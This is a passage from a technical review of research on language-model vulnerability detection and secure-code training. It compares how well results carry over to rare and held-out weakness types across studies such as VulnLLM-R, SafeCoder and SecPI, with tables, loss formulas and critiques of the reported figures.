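The test covered 24 weakness types in Python, six of them absent from training, and 45 in C and C++, 14 of them absent from training. Nie and colleagues compared the finished model with two other versions, one trained to answer without reasoning and one trained on the teachers' raw traces, without filtering, hints or summaries. The table shows the F1 scores. The columns for all types include the types absent from training.

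| Version | Python, all types | Python, held-out | C, all types | C, held-out | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

VulnLLM-R scored about as well on held-out types as on the full test in Python, and slightly better in C. The answers-only version scored 37.6% lower on held-out types than on the full test in Python, and 12.9% lower in C. But it outscored VulnLLM-R on the full test in both languages, so reasoning seems to have made the detector worse on familiar types. These results are what one would expect if the answers-only version had learned features specific to its training types.

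The version trained on raw traces had by far the lowest held-out score in C, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. The filtering, hints and summaries must have contributed a great deal, but the table doesn't show each one's effect on held-out types, because the raw version lacked all three.

Comparing versions on the same held-out functions is more informative than comparing held-out types with all types. In C, the held-out types may simply have been easier, which would explain why VulnLLM-R scored higher on them. The Python test also has only 142 functions. If the six held-out types had an average share, they accounted for about 36 of these, so there could easily be a real difference despite the near-identical scores of 0.719 and 0.723. The C result is based on more data, perhaps 400 functions by the same calculation. Calculating the share of the gain retained would also require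 the original model's score on the held-out types and the score of a version trained on them.

The model saw no Java in this training, but its Java score is less impressive than it looks. The Java test consisted entirely of Juliet programs, and the C training data also included Juliet programs.

The experiment tests held-out types more than rare ones. Before splitting the data, Nie and colleagues excluded weaknesses that were rarely observed, not very severe or had few examples, and they prioritized weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous ones. Qwen's earlier training probably also included text about most of the held-out types, so a weakness with little public documentation could be much harder to detect.

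Nie and colleagues also built the model into an agent that searches a whole project for relevant code. The agent found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects. These were new instances, but not necessarily new types of weakness.

### Common and rare types in PrimeVul

In *VulInstruct*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared common and rare types directly. Their system looks up past vulnerabilities similar to the code in question, along with the security rules they broke, and adds these to the model's prompt without training the model. New vulnerabilities often repeat old ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a Google Project Zero finding that at least half of 18 zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 were variants of ones that developers had already patched.

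For example, a messaging library called libgadu failed to check that a certificate belonged to the server it was contacting. The system derived a general rule from the repair, that programs must make this check, and later used it to find the same omission in e2guardian, an unrelated program. Such rules seem to be more useful than the vulnerability reports they are drawn from. F1 fell from 45.0 to 36.5 when the researchers supplied the raw reports instead.

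The test used 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and their repaired versions. Zhu and colleagues ranked the 62 weakness types by frequency and split them into the 31 most common, with 91.7% of the vulnerable samples, and the 31 rarest, with 8.3%. A detection counted only if the model also identified the root cause. GPTLens and VulTrial, the other two systems in the comparison, have several model instances debate the code.

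| System | 31 most common types | 31 rarest types |
|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| GPTLens | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| VulTrial | 21.4% | 14.4% |

All three did worse on the rare half, but that half contains only about 36 samples, barely more than one per type. If the scores pool the samples, VulInstruct found about ten of the rare vulnerabilities and GPTLens about nine. The 95% interval for ten out of 36 runs from 16% to 44%, which includes VulInstruct's score on the common half. The results are consistent with either a moderate drop in performance on rare types or almost none.

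Rarity may matter more when the detector has to name the weakness. In *VULREAD*, Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) plotted how often each CWE appeared in the training data against how often R2Vul, an earlier reasoning detector, identified it correctly. Accuracy was low overall, and models tended to label rare types as a common or closely related CWE. In one case, R2Vul correctly flagged a function with a memory leak but labeled it CWE-763, which covers releasing an invalid pointer.

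Mukhtar and colleagues tried to correct this with a knowledge graph, a database that links CWE entries to broad security concepts and to features of code such as library calls. A larger model used the graph to write two explanations of each training function, one consistent with the correct label and one deliberately wrong. A smaller model learned to prefer the consistent explanation, and it had access to the graph during testing. With this method, a Qwen model scored 0.356 macro F1 and 0.223 micro F1 on PrimeVul, compared with 0.031 and 0.049 after ordinary fine-tuning.

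The macro average is higher than the micro average, which is unusual. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model did better on rare types than on common ones. The scoring may partly explain the result. Mukhtar and colleagues took the CWE numbers from the text of the explanation, and the graph sometimes supplied several candidates. The model might mention all of them, which would give it a better chance of including the right one. Even with this help, a micro F1 of 0.223 means that the model got most of its labels wrong.

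### Near-chance results on Linux code

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) report much worse results on CWE-Trace, a test they built from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It includes the code before and after each repair, giving 834 samples of 74 weakness types. Two reviewers checked each sample and kept related functions together when a vulnerability involved more than one. Half of the samples are vulnerable, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

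They tested eight existing models, then fine-tuned three models on each of five public datasets, which made 15 more. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. CodeLlama without fine-tuning scored highest, at 52.1%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 50.4%.

Most models leaned heavily toward one answer rather than guessing at random. On the vulnerabilities from before 2025, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the vulnerable samples but passed only 4.5% of the repaired ones. GPT-4.1-mini did the opposite, flagging 6% of the vulnerable samples and passing 94% of the repaired ones. Both averaged about 50% because each gave the same answer nearly every time. Fine-tuning often changed a model's usual answer without making it better at telling vulnerable samples from repaired ones.

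Zibaeirad and Vieira also compared weakness types that were in the fine-tuning data with types that were not. On the vulnerabilities from 2025, Qwen3-4B improved by almost the same amount on both, mainly because training taught it to give an answer. Before fine-tuning, it had declined to answer most of the time, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. The similar gains are therefore weak evidence of transfer to unseen types. The other two models got worse on both sets of types.

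The results were different for naming the weakness. One of the fine-tuning datasets, VDISC, has labels for only five types. After training on it, all three models improved by 27 to 33 percentage points at naming those types but didn't improve on the others. This is consistent with narrow learning, but the test had only 15 samples of the five types, so each gain amounts to four or five more correct answers.

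The fine-tuned models may not have learned to detect even the familiar types. In a separate check on balanced data from the training sources, performance stayed close to chance on both the training and validation portions. If training produces no real gain on common types, no gain can carry over to rare ones. CWE-Trace is therefore strong evidence that this kind of training can fail, but weak evidence about how far successful training generalizes.

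### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because CWE-Trace uses accuracy and VulnLLM-R uses F1, which can be respectable even for a detector that flags almost everything. The figures above give DeepSeek-R1 an F1 of 0.66 on the older Linux vulnerabilities, even though its accuracy was 50%. VulnLLM-R's F1 of 0.72 in Python is close to this but not equivalent, because Nie and colleagues also scored whether the detector named the correct CWE, which it cannot do just by flagging everything.

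Model size explains little. Zibaeirad and Vieira had no success with Qwen3-4B, but Li, Yu and colleagues improved the same model on real C and C++ code. They gave it the surrounding functions and fine-tuned it on reasoning traces that a judge model had checked against the vulnerability's description and repair. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right verdict, finding the faulty lines and explaining the cause. F1 rose from 15.2 to 28.3 after fine-tuning and to 40.1 after reinforcement learning. The resulting model, VULPO-4B, still judged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function correctly in only 22.6% of attempts, up from 7.5%.

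The lack of reasoning traces in the CWE-Trace training is a more plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the answers-only version of VulnLLM-R was also trained without traces and scored 0.784 on C.

Training data probably matters more. Many public datasets label functions automatically from the patch that fixed a vulnerability, and a patch often changes functions that were not vulnerable. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked 281 training samples that shared a CVE with their test and found that about 31% had the wrong CWE label. The work of Nie and colleagues supports this explanation. They first trained on the original PrimeVul training set and got poor models, which they attributed to wrong labels and missing context. Their better results came after they cleaned the data.

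The test data also matters. VulnLLM-R's training and test samples came largely from the same collections, including Juliet. Li, Yu and colleagues ran VulnLLM-R on their own test of real C and C++ functions, where its F1 was 12.2, below the 15.2 of Qwen3-4B without extra training. In about 90% of attempts, VulnLLM-R missed the known vulnerability and raised no false alarm about it in the repaired version. The scoring was strict, since a detector got no credit for reporting a different flaw, and Li, Yu and colleagues were comparing VulnLLM-R with their own model. Even so, a change of dataset seems to have hurt VulnLLM-R far more than a change of weakness type within its original dataset.

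Differences in data quality and choice of test therefore explain more of the conflict than differences between the models. Testing VulnLLM-R on CWE-Trace and training the CWE-Trace models on VulnLLM-R's cleaned data would show how much each factor contributes.

### Difficult types and rare types

A detector may score low on a rare type for reasons other than its rarity. Li, Yu and colleagues compared how many vulnerabilities of each major type various models caught. The models did relatively well on integer overflows and on buffer copies without a size check, which often involve recognizable operations. VULPO-4B had its clearest advantage on mistakes such as using memory after it has been released, where the detector has to follow the program over a longer stretch.

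Every model did poorly on improper access control (CWE-284), even though this weakness is not rare. It was one of the major types in the dataset and is on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. It is hard to detect because the code often contains nothing visibly unsafe. For example, a function that deletes a user's account may work correctly except that it doesn't check whether the person asking is an administrator. Detecting the missing check requires information about who is supposed to have permission. That information may be in another file or not in any code at all, so more training examples would not supply it.

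The results for the five groups that Steenhoek and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. Value errors had the fewest examples, but models often got some of their best scores on them. Resource errors had more than twice as many examples but were the hardest group for most of the models. One possible reason is that the code that acquires a resource may be far from the code that releases it.

Difficulty also varies within a type. In *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 100% on access control (CWE-284) without any examples in its prompt. The test covered programs that fetch a record by its identifier without checking whether the user may see it. Detecting this flaw takes only limited reasoning across functions, so it is probably easier than detecting many CWE-284 flaws in the Linux kernel or other large projects. Two tests of the same CWE can therefore give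 opposite impressions of how hard it is.

Researchers could separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty by varying the number of training examples of a single type and keeping the test the same. If the score barely changes, the type is hard for a reason other than rarity.

Small research models are also a poor guide to what the best systems can do. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compares five specialized detectors with two general-purpose agents on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types. The agents found the most, but the specialized detectors found some that the agents missed.

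*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives results for leading models from spring 2026 on 150 functions from the VulnLLM-R benchmark. Stronger models have come out since. The paper argues for specialized security models, and the one it features, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, had the highest accuracy.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught (of 78) | Safe functions flagged (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
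| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 |

Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 36% of the safe ones. All the models failed on some of the same samples, including pairs of similar weaknesses that they mixed up. One pair was missing authorization (CWE-862), where a program never checks a user's permission, and incorrect authorization (CWE-863), where it checks wrongly. Both are on MITRE's 2025 list, so a shortage of real cases probably doesn't explain the confusion.

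## Training language models to write secure code

Training on common weaknesses might generalize better for writing code than for detecting mistakes. A model that writes code can often avoid a mistake by using a standard safe method, even if it could not have found the same mistake in someone else's code. So far the evidence is mixed. An early method produced almost no improvement on unseen weaknesses, while a recent one improved a model's code on a cluster of them.

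### How researchers judge the code

Researchers give the model a task in which a particular weakness could easily arise, such as deleting a user-supplied email address from a database, and then check the program it writes. The easiest check to run is static analysis, in which software searches the code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. Many studies use CodeQL, an analyzer from GitHub. Static analysis finds only mistakes its rules cover, so it may be least reliable for rare types of mistakes.

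Researchers can also have a language model judge the code. This is useful for C and C++ programs, which are hard to compile in large numbers. However, the judge and the model under test may be bad at recognizing the same rare weaknesses, which would make the code look safer than it is.

Running the code gives stronger evidence. If a program should only read files from one folder, a tester can request `../../etc/passwd`, a path that may lead outside the folder to a list of the system's user accounts. If the program returns the list, it is certainly vulnerable, but if it blocks the request, it may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

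Security evaluations also have to measure correctness, since a program that does nothing is secure. *RESCUE* reports that INDICT, a system in which model instances criticize the code over several rounds, raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the security checks from 61.3% to 84.1%. But the share that worked correctly fell from 83.3% to 48.5%, and the share that were both secure and correct fell from 51.2% to 41.9%.

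### Learning from pairs of secure and vulnerable code

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which trains a model on pairs of programs that do the same thing, one secure and one vulnerable. Later studies often use SafeCoder for comparison.

To find such pairs, He and colleagues searched more than 145 million changes to public GitHub projects. They filtered the changes by keyword and size, which left about 150,000 likely security fixes. CodeQL could analyze about 25,000 of these and confirmed that 1,211 had removed a vulnerability. After cleaning the data and removing some examples of two overrepresented weakness types, they had 465 pairs. They added an older dataset, which brought the total to 1,268 examples of 25 weakness types in six programming languages. For each new pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that described what both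 versions do but didn't mention security.

In one pair, the instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key, which is used in encryption. The secure version makes a key of 2,048 bits and the vulnerable one a key of 1,024 bits, which is too short. Everything else is identical. On average, only about 9% of the tokens in a program belong to the security change, so ordinary training would mostly teach the model to reproduce the other 91%. SafeCoder trains only on the tokens that differ, using two losses (quantities that training tries to make small):

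Loss on the secure version = −Σ mₜ log Pₜ

Loss on the vulnerable version = −Σ mₜ log(1 − Pₜ)

Here Pₜ is the model's probability for token t, given the instruction and the code so far, and mₜ is 1 if the token differs between the two versions and 0 otherwise. The first loss falls as the secure tokens become more probable, and the second falls as the vulnerable tokens become less probable. For example, the token "1024" adds about 2.3 to the second loss if its probability is 0.9, but only about 0.1 if its probability is 0.1. The model also trains on ordinary instructions in the same run so that it keeps its other abilities.

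He and colleagues also tried to compensate for rare cases in their data. They treated each combination of weakness type and programming language as a class, and copied randomly chosen examples from the small classes until each had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. With StarCoder-1B, a small code model, this oversampling raised the average security score and made the results more consistent across five training runs. Going beyond 20 examples per class helped little. Oversampling adds no new information about a rare type and only gives it more weight in training. The reported scores combine all the classes, so they don't show how much the small ones gained.

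SafeCoder worked very well on the vulnerability types in its training data. The main test used CodeQL to check 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios. StarCoder-1B's code was secure 62.9% of the time after ordinary instruction training and 92.1% of the time with SafeCoder, and the model remained almost as good at general programming.

He et al. then tested four of their six models on weaknesses absent from the training data. The table compares ordinary instruction training with the same training plus SafeCoder.

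| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, SafeCoder | Unseen types, ordinary training | Unseen types, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 57.7% | 67.4% |

These models gained an average of 25 percentage points on the main test but less than two on the unseen types. Mistral-7B gained 9.7 points on those types, while the other three models got slightly worse on average. Mistral-7B's gain could be real transfer, since it was one of the two most capable general-purpose models in the study and may have had more existing knowledge to draw on. But with one figure per model, the gain could also reflect chance differences between training runs.

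Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained models on only the older dataset, which covers nine weakness types. On the full 60 scenarios, StarCoder-1B scored 74.1% and Phi-2 scored 69.2%, slightly below the 69.9% Phi-2 had scored without any security training. The models did badly on the weakness types missing from the older dataset.

SafeCoder's focus on the changed tokens may partly explain why it transfers poorly. From the RSA pair, a model can learn to prefer "2048" to "1024", but that doesn't help it decide whether to trust an uploaded file. The focus did help with familiar types, since StarCoder-1B's score on the main test fell to 79.9% when He and colleagues trained it on all the tokens.

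SafeCoder has also been less effective on newer models. In a test in *RESCUE*, SafeCoder raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that were secure from 61.3% to 74.0%, but the share that were both secure and correct rose only from 51.2% to 56.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the latter share fell from 53.7% to 52.4%. The comparison is a little unfair because He and colleagues designed SafeCoder to be part of instruction training, which these models had already been through.

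### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The vulnerable programs in SafeCoder's data came from human programmers, who may not make the same mistakes as the model. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (June 2026) introduces Tree-like Self-Play, which uses the model's own code instead.

The method starts with 1,353 secure C and C++ functions from DiverseVul. A language model marks the "risk nodes" in each function, the points where a careless programmer could have introduced a vulnerability. Security experts separately marked 15% of the functions and closely agreed with the model. For example, if a function copies text with `strncpy`, the risk node comes just before that name, where a programmer might have written `strcpy` instead. `strncpy` limits how much it copies, while `strcpy` has no limit and can write past the end of the buffer.

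The model under training then receives the code up to the risk node and writes its own continuation. Training makes the original secure version more probable relative to the model's version, using the loss

log(1 + exp(−[f(secure) − f(own)]))

where f is a scaled measure of how much more probable a program has become since the start of the round:

f(program) = λ log(current probability / probability at the start of the round)

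At the start of a round, both values of f are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the secure version gains probability relative to the model's own continuation. The updated model then writes new continuations for the next round. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the model's continuation is insecure, so some training pairs may push the model away from good code.

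The test of unseen weaknesses compares this method with the original model, plain fine-tuning on secure code, and a simpler form of self-play without risk nodes. Each table cell gives the number of affected files, then the number of vulnerabilities.

| Model | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Simple self-play | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 51 / 64 | 44 / 50 | 32 / 42 | 27 / 34 |
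| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26 / 30 | 39 / 58 | 34 / 41 | 21 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 29 / 37 | 46 / 56 | 40 / 46 | 27 / 32 |

CodeLlama-7B's code had 34 vulnerabilities after Tree-like Self-Play, compared with 50 after plain fine-tuning. The paper's text gives the first figure as 27, which is actually the number of affected files.

It is also unclear whether all the test types were unseen. One passage describes the test set as 150 samples from DiverseVul covering 40 types that were not among the 110 in training, which is plausible because DiverseVul has 150 types. Another describes it as all 40 types in CodeQL's standard benchmark, which it calls widely recognized as critical. It would be surprising if none of those were among the 110 training types.

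Tree-like Self-Play reduced vulnerabilities by an average of 25% compared with the original models. The reduction was 47% for CodeLlama-7B and about 13% for each of the two Qwen models. If each model was tested on 150 programs, the share of files with vulnerabilities fell from 34% to 18% for CodeLlama-7B, which is unlikely to be chance, and from 17% to 14% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which could easily be chance. A language model also judged the C and C++ code, which adds some uncertainty to all the counts.

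Most surprisingly, plain fine-tuning almost doubled the number of vulnerabilities in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code, from 30 to 58. The paper attributes this to the model memorizing specific fixes. But memorizing fixes for other weaknesses should leave the number of unseen ones roughly unchanged, so memorization doesn't explain the increase.

Fine-tuning may instead have led the model to write more complete programs, which have more places for vulnerabilities to occur. The model's success rate on HumanEval, a test of general Python programming, rose from 51.6% to 73.3%. Before fine-tuning, it may have produced many fragments too short to contain a vulnerability. The results for CodeLlama-7B fit this explanation, since fine-tuning didn't improve its HumanEval score and its vulnerabilities fell.

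Completeness can't explain the whole difference, though. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored about the same on HumanEval after Tree-like Self-Play (55.3%) as after simple self-play (55.7%), but its code had 32 vulnerabilities instead of 46. So the risk nodes seem to have helped. HumanEval is only a rough guide to how complete a model's C code is, and counting vulnerabilities only in programs that work would be better.

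The results also varied by type of weakness. On the paper's main C and C++ test, Tree-like Self-Play did much better than simple self-play on mistakes that a programmer can avoid in a single line, such as unchecked return values, which fell from 12 to zero. It did worse on null pointers (14 against 7) and on using memory after releasing it (7 against 3), where the bad decision and its consequence may be far apart. Training that concentrates on single decision points may not teach a model to handle these mistakes.

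### Teaching a model to look for weaknesses

SecPI, published by Wang and colleagues in April 2026, trains a reasoning model to consider possible weaknesses before it writes any code. In one of their examples, QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model, was told to write a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Without further instructions, it inserted the name directly into the page, which allows cross-site scripting. When also told to write secure code, it removed spaces from the name, which does not prevent the attack. After SecPI training, it identified the risk without a reminder and converted the dangerous characters into harmless text.

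The training has three steps. Wang and colleagues first took about a tenth of KodCode, a large collection of ordinary Python problems, and used a language model to select the 1,327 problems whose solutions could contain a vulnerability.

DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, then solved each problem following a prompt to list the weaknesses that might arise, write working code, and check that the code avoided them. In its traces, the model goes through each possible weakness in turn and dismisses those that don't apply.

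In the last step, the smaller model trained on the problem, the reasoning trace and the solution, but without the special prompt, so it learned to produce this kind of analysis in response to an ordinary request. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100, including the cost of the traces.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on CWEval, which runs attacks against the finished programs. The share of QwQ 32B's programs that were both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. Among correct programs, the share that were secure rose from 57.5% to 87.5%. These figures imply that the share of correct programs fell from about 84% to 71%, so training made the code more secure but also made it work less often. On LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming, the model's score fell from 59.4% to 52.6%.

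Training also made QwQ 32B consider security more consistently in its reasoning. Before training, only 45.5% of its traces contained any security-related word, and they mentioned the relevant weakness about 15% of the time. After training, every trace contained a security-related word, but the traces still mentioned the relevant weakness only about 52% of the time.

Wang and colleagues gave the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, the correct CWE numbers, which identify the weaknesses to avoid. A model trained on the resulting traces wrote much less secure code than one trained on traces from the ordinary SecPI prompt, even though a prompt with the correct CWE numbers worked better than any other for an untrained model.

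The reason seems to be that the traces left out the step the smaller model most needed to learn. In one problem, the program has to update a Python package whose name comes from the user. A teacher that isn't given the answer works out that a malicious name could contain a system command, identifies this as command injection, and then considers three other weaknesses. A teacher that is told the problem is command injection can treat this as a requirement and go straight to the repair. A model trained on such traces learns to fix a known weakness but not to identify which weakness applies, and real users don't supply that information. Hints did help in training VulnLLM-R, but most of its examples came from attempts without hints.

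### From injection to memory safety and back

Wang and colleagues' cluster test, run with QwQ 32B, is one of the hardest held-out tests in this area. The injection cluster has 27 types, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and reading files outside the permitted folder. The memory-safety cluster has 15, including out-of-bounds reads and writes, integer overflow and a few looser matches such as infinite loops. The training data excluded any problem that also had a label from the test cluster.

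When models trained on injection flaws were tested on memory safety, the share of programs that were both correct and secure reportedly rose by 8.9 percentage points. In the reverse direction, it rose by 24.8 points. Among correct programs, the share that were secure rose by 26.0 and 39.3 points, respectively. The abstract gives the 8.9-point gain as 9.9 points.

The levels in the same table can't be right. After training on injection, the table lists 73.3% of programs as correct and secure, but only 51.3% of correct programs as secure. The first figure can't be higher than the second, because both count the same programs and the first divides by all programs rather than only the correct ones. The figures for the other direction, 89.3% and 68.8%, have the same problem.

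The two labels probably weren't just swapped. If they had been, the share of correct programs would have risen from about 39% to 70% in one direction and from about 46% to 77% in the other, but full SecPI training made QwQ 32B's programs correct less often. The appendix doesn't contain corrected levels. All the reported changes are positive, so there probably was a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

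The result is still stronger evidence of transfer than SafeCoder's or Tree-like Self-Play's, because the two clusters have little in common. Escaping a user's text for a web page and checking an array index require quite different code. All the training problems were in Python, which manages memory automatically, so few could have involved a classic buffer overflow. Many of the memory-safety examples probably involved programs that request too much memory, one of the most common labels in the full dataset. The model's improvement on injection after this training suggests that it had learned something broad.

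However, the split removed problems by label, regardless of what the traces discussed. DeepSeek-R1's trace for an injection problem may have raised a memory weakness and then ruled it out, as the prompt encouraged. The smaller model could therefore have trained on traces that named many held-out weaknesses and explained why they did or didn't apply. Researchers could test this by deleting every trace that mentions the held-out cluster and retraining. They would also need a model trained on that cluster to calculate what share of the gain is retained without it.

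### Smaller held-out tests

*DeepGuard* reports success on four held-out types: improper input validation, memory-buffer errors (CWE-119), unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from data that an attacker may have altered) and incorrect file permissions. The results appear only as a chart. The share of correct programs that were secure stayed high for all five models, while an older method, SVEN, did noticeably worse on some.

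The test is easier than it sounds because the training data included out-of-bounds reads and writes, which are closely related to CWE-119. For example, one held-out task is to return the value at a user-chosen position in an array, and the test for out-of-bounds reads contains almost the same task.

Besides training the model, DeepGuard adds a small network that learns to tell secure code from vulnerable code using the model's last four layers. While the model writes, DeepGuard raises the probability of tokens from secure training examples and lowers the probability of tokens from vulnerable ones. For instance, it makes the letter `f` that begins a formatted string in Python less probable, because programmers often use such strings to insert user text into a command.

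For Seed-Coder-8B, this steering accounted for the whole gain on the main test. The share of programs that were both correct and secure was 61.8% for the original model, 80.7% for the full system and 61.5% without steering, so training alone made almost no difference. If the same is true on the held-out types, the apparent transfer may come from a few tokens that help against several weaknesses. Steering also reduced Seed-Coder-8B's HumanEval score from 79.6% to 72.1%.

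*RESCUE* leaves the model unchanged. It turns SafeCoder's training data into a library of security advice and short code examples, and adds the most relevant entries to the prompt. It finds these by having the model draft the code and explain what could go wrong, then comparing both with past vulnerabilities. For weakness types that the library doesn't cover, the average gain was reportedly 3.9 points. This is modest, but it shows that advice about one weakness can help with another without further training.

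### New skill or existing knowledge

A model trained to avoid injection flaws that then also avoids memory errors may have learned a new general skill, such as working out what an attacker could do with each input. Or the training may only have made it apply what it had already learned about security from ordinary text, which researchers call elicitation.

SecPI provides the best evidence for elicitation, because Wang and colleagues also gave their special prompt to the original models. The table shows the share of programs on CWEval that were both correct and secure.

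| Model | Original | Original with the special prompt | After SecPI, no special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

Prompting QwQ 32B for a security analysis helped nearly as much as training it. The prompt doesn't specify the relevant weakness or how to fix it, so the model must already have been able to avoid many of the mistakes. Across the four models, the prompt alone gained an average of 5.7 points, compared with 9.3 from training. But it did little for Qwen 32B-D, which improved much more with training.

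Wang and colleagues also trained QwQ 32B on its own traces instead of DeepSeek-R1's, so that no knowledge could come from a stronger model. Its score still rose from 48.2% to 56.8%. Other results suggest that the habit of analysis matters more than the particular weaknesses in the training data. When the problems had no apparent security relevance but the teacher still used the special prompt, the share of correct programs that were secure rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 points for the usual problems. Much of the improvement came from the first 437 examples, a small number for teaching a model about dozens of weaknesses, but one that could be enough to change a habit.

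Some results fit this explanation less well. Qwen 32B-D gained only 0.7 points from training on its own traces, compared with 7.2 from DeepSeek-R1's. It may have lacked knowledge that the stronger teacher supplied, or it may have written less useful traces. Training on competitive programming puzzles made QwQ 32B's code slightly worse overall, so the training problems need some relation to practical software.

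Models also differ in how much they benefit from security hints they write themselves. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested having models list the likely vulnerabilities in a task before writing the code. This reduced insecure code by 12.4% for GPT-4o but by only 1.9% on average, and some smaller models did slightly worse. The most useful hints named the right weakness, explained how it could arise in that task and described how to avoid it. Writing such a hint requires a fair amount of knowledge about the weakness.

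This may also be why SafeCoder transferred so little. He et al. found that asking the models of that time for secure code didn't significantly help. Either those models knew less about security or they couldn't apply what they knew without reasoning first, so there was less for training to elicit.

Yan and colleagues also reportedly found that models make mistakes about equally often on common and less common weaknesses. If missing knowledge were the main problem, we would expect more mistakes on the less common ones, so the finding fits the idea that models often don't take security into account at all. But a weakness can be uncommon in software and still be well documented, so the result may not apply to weaknesses that rarely appear in the models' training data.

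The difference between elicitation and a new skill matters most for novel categories. Elicitation could help with a rare but well-documented weakness such as LDAP injection. It wouldn't help with a kind of attack that nobody had described when the model was trained, whereas a general skill might.

Researchers could invent a weakness to test whether secure-code training teaches a new skill or elicits one the model already has. They could write a fictional programming library in which one function is dangerous under certain conditions, and include its manual in the prompt. The manual would describe what the function does without calling it a security risk. No model could have read about this weakness before, so avoiding it would require working out the danger from the manual. If secure-code training helped with documented weaknesses but not invented ones, this would point to elicitation. An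 improvement on both would be evidence of a new skill, unless the original model did equally well when asked to look for security problems.

A second test would compare weaknesses that a model knows well with ones it barely knows. Before any safety training, researchers could ask the model to explain each held-out weakness and repair a short example. If training elicits knowledge the model already has, the gains should be concentrated among the weaknesses it could already explain and repair. If training teaches a new skill, the model should also improve on the others, as long as the prompt contains enough information to work out a safe solution.

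## Adding rare categories to the training data

Developers who know which categories are rare don't have to rely on transfer. They can give the few existing examples more weight in training or create new ones. Extra weight has brought only small gains on rare weaknesses. Generated examples look more promising, though researchers have hardly tested them on real code containing rare weaknesses.

### Resampling and reweighting

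Suppose a training set has 990 examples of SQL injection and 10 of LDAP injection. Oversampling includes each LDAP example 99 times, so that the model sees both types equally often. Undersampling keeps only 10 of the SQL examples, which wastes most of the data. A compromise is to draw examples of type c with probability

n_c^q / Σ n_j^q

where n_c is the number of examples of type c and the sum covers all types. Setting q to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 makes all types equally likely. With q at 0.5, the LDAP share rises from 1% to about 9%.

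Full balancing becomes impractical when there are many rare types. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 examples of one type and five examples of each of 499 others. Copying the rare examples until every type had 1,000 would turn 3,495 examples into 500,000, with each rare example appearing 200 times. SafeCoder avoided this by raising small classes only to a fixed minimum size. Another method, SMOTE, creates new examples by averaging the numerical features of existing ones, but averaging two pieces of source code doesn't produce a program.

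Changing the loss has a similar effect without any copying. For a classifier that gives the correct type a probability of p, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p. Class weighting multiplies this by a weight for the type:

Class-weighted loss = −w_c log p, where w_c = N / (K × n_c)

N is the total number of examples and K is the number of types. Here, each SQL example gets a weight of about 0.5 and each LDAP example gets a weight of 50.

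Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, depends on how well the model handles an example instead of on the example's type:

Focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

The number γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. The table shows what happens with γ = 2 if the model gives the correct type a probability of 0.9 on every SQL example and 0.1 on every LDAP example.

| Loss | One SQL example | One LDAP example | LDAP share of total loss |
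|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 2.30 | 18% |
| Class-weighted | 0.053 | 115 | 96% |
| Focal | 0.001 | 1.87 | 95% |

Class weights and focal loss both make the ten LDAP examples dominate training, but they would differ if the model already handled LDAP well. With p at 0.9 on every example, the LDAP share would be 50% with class weights and 1% with focal loss.

Class weights and focal loss can also magnify labeling errors. With these class weights, one mislabeled LDAP example counts as much as 99 SQL examples. Focal loss gives relatively more weight to mislabeled examples of any type, because a good model gives the wrong label a low probability. This is a serious drawback for vulnerability datasets, where many labels are wrong.

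### Small gains on rare types

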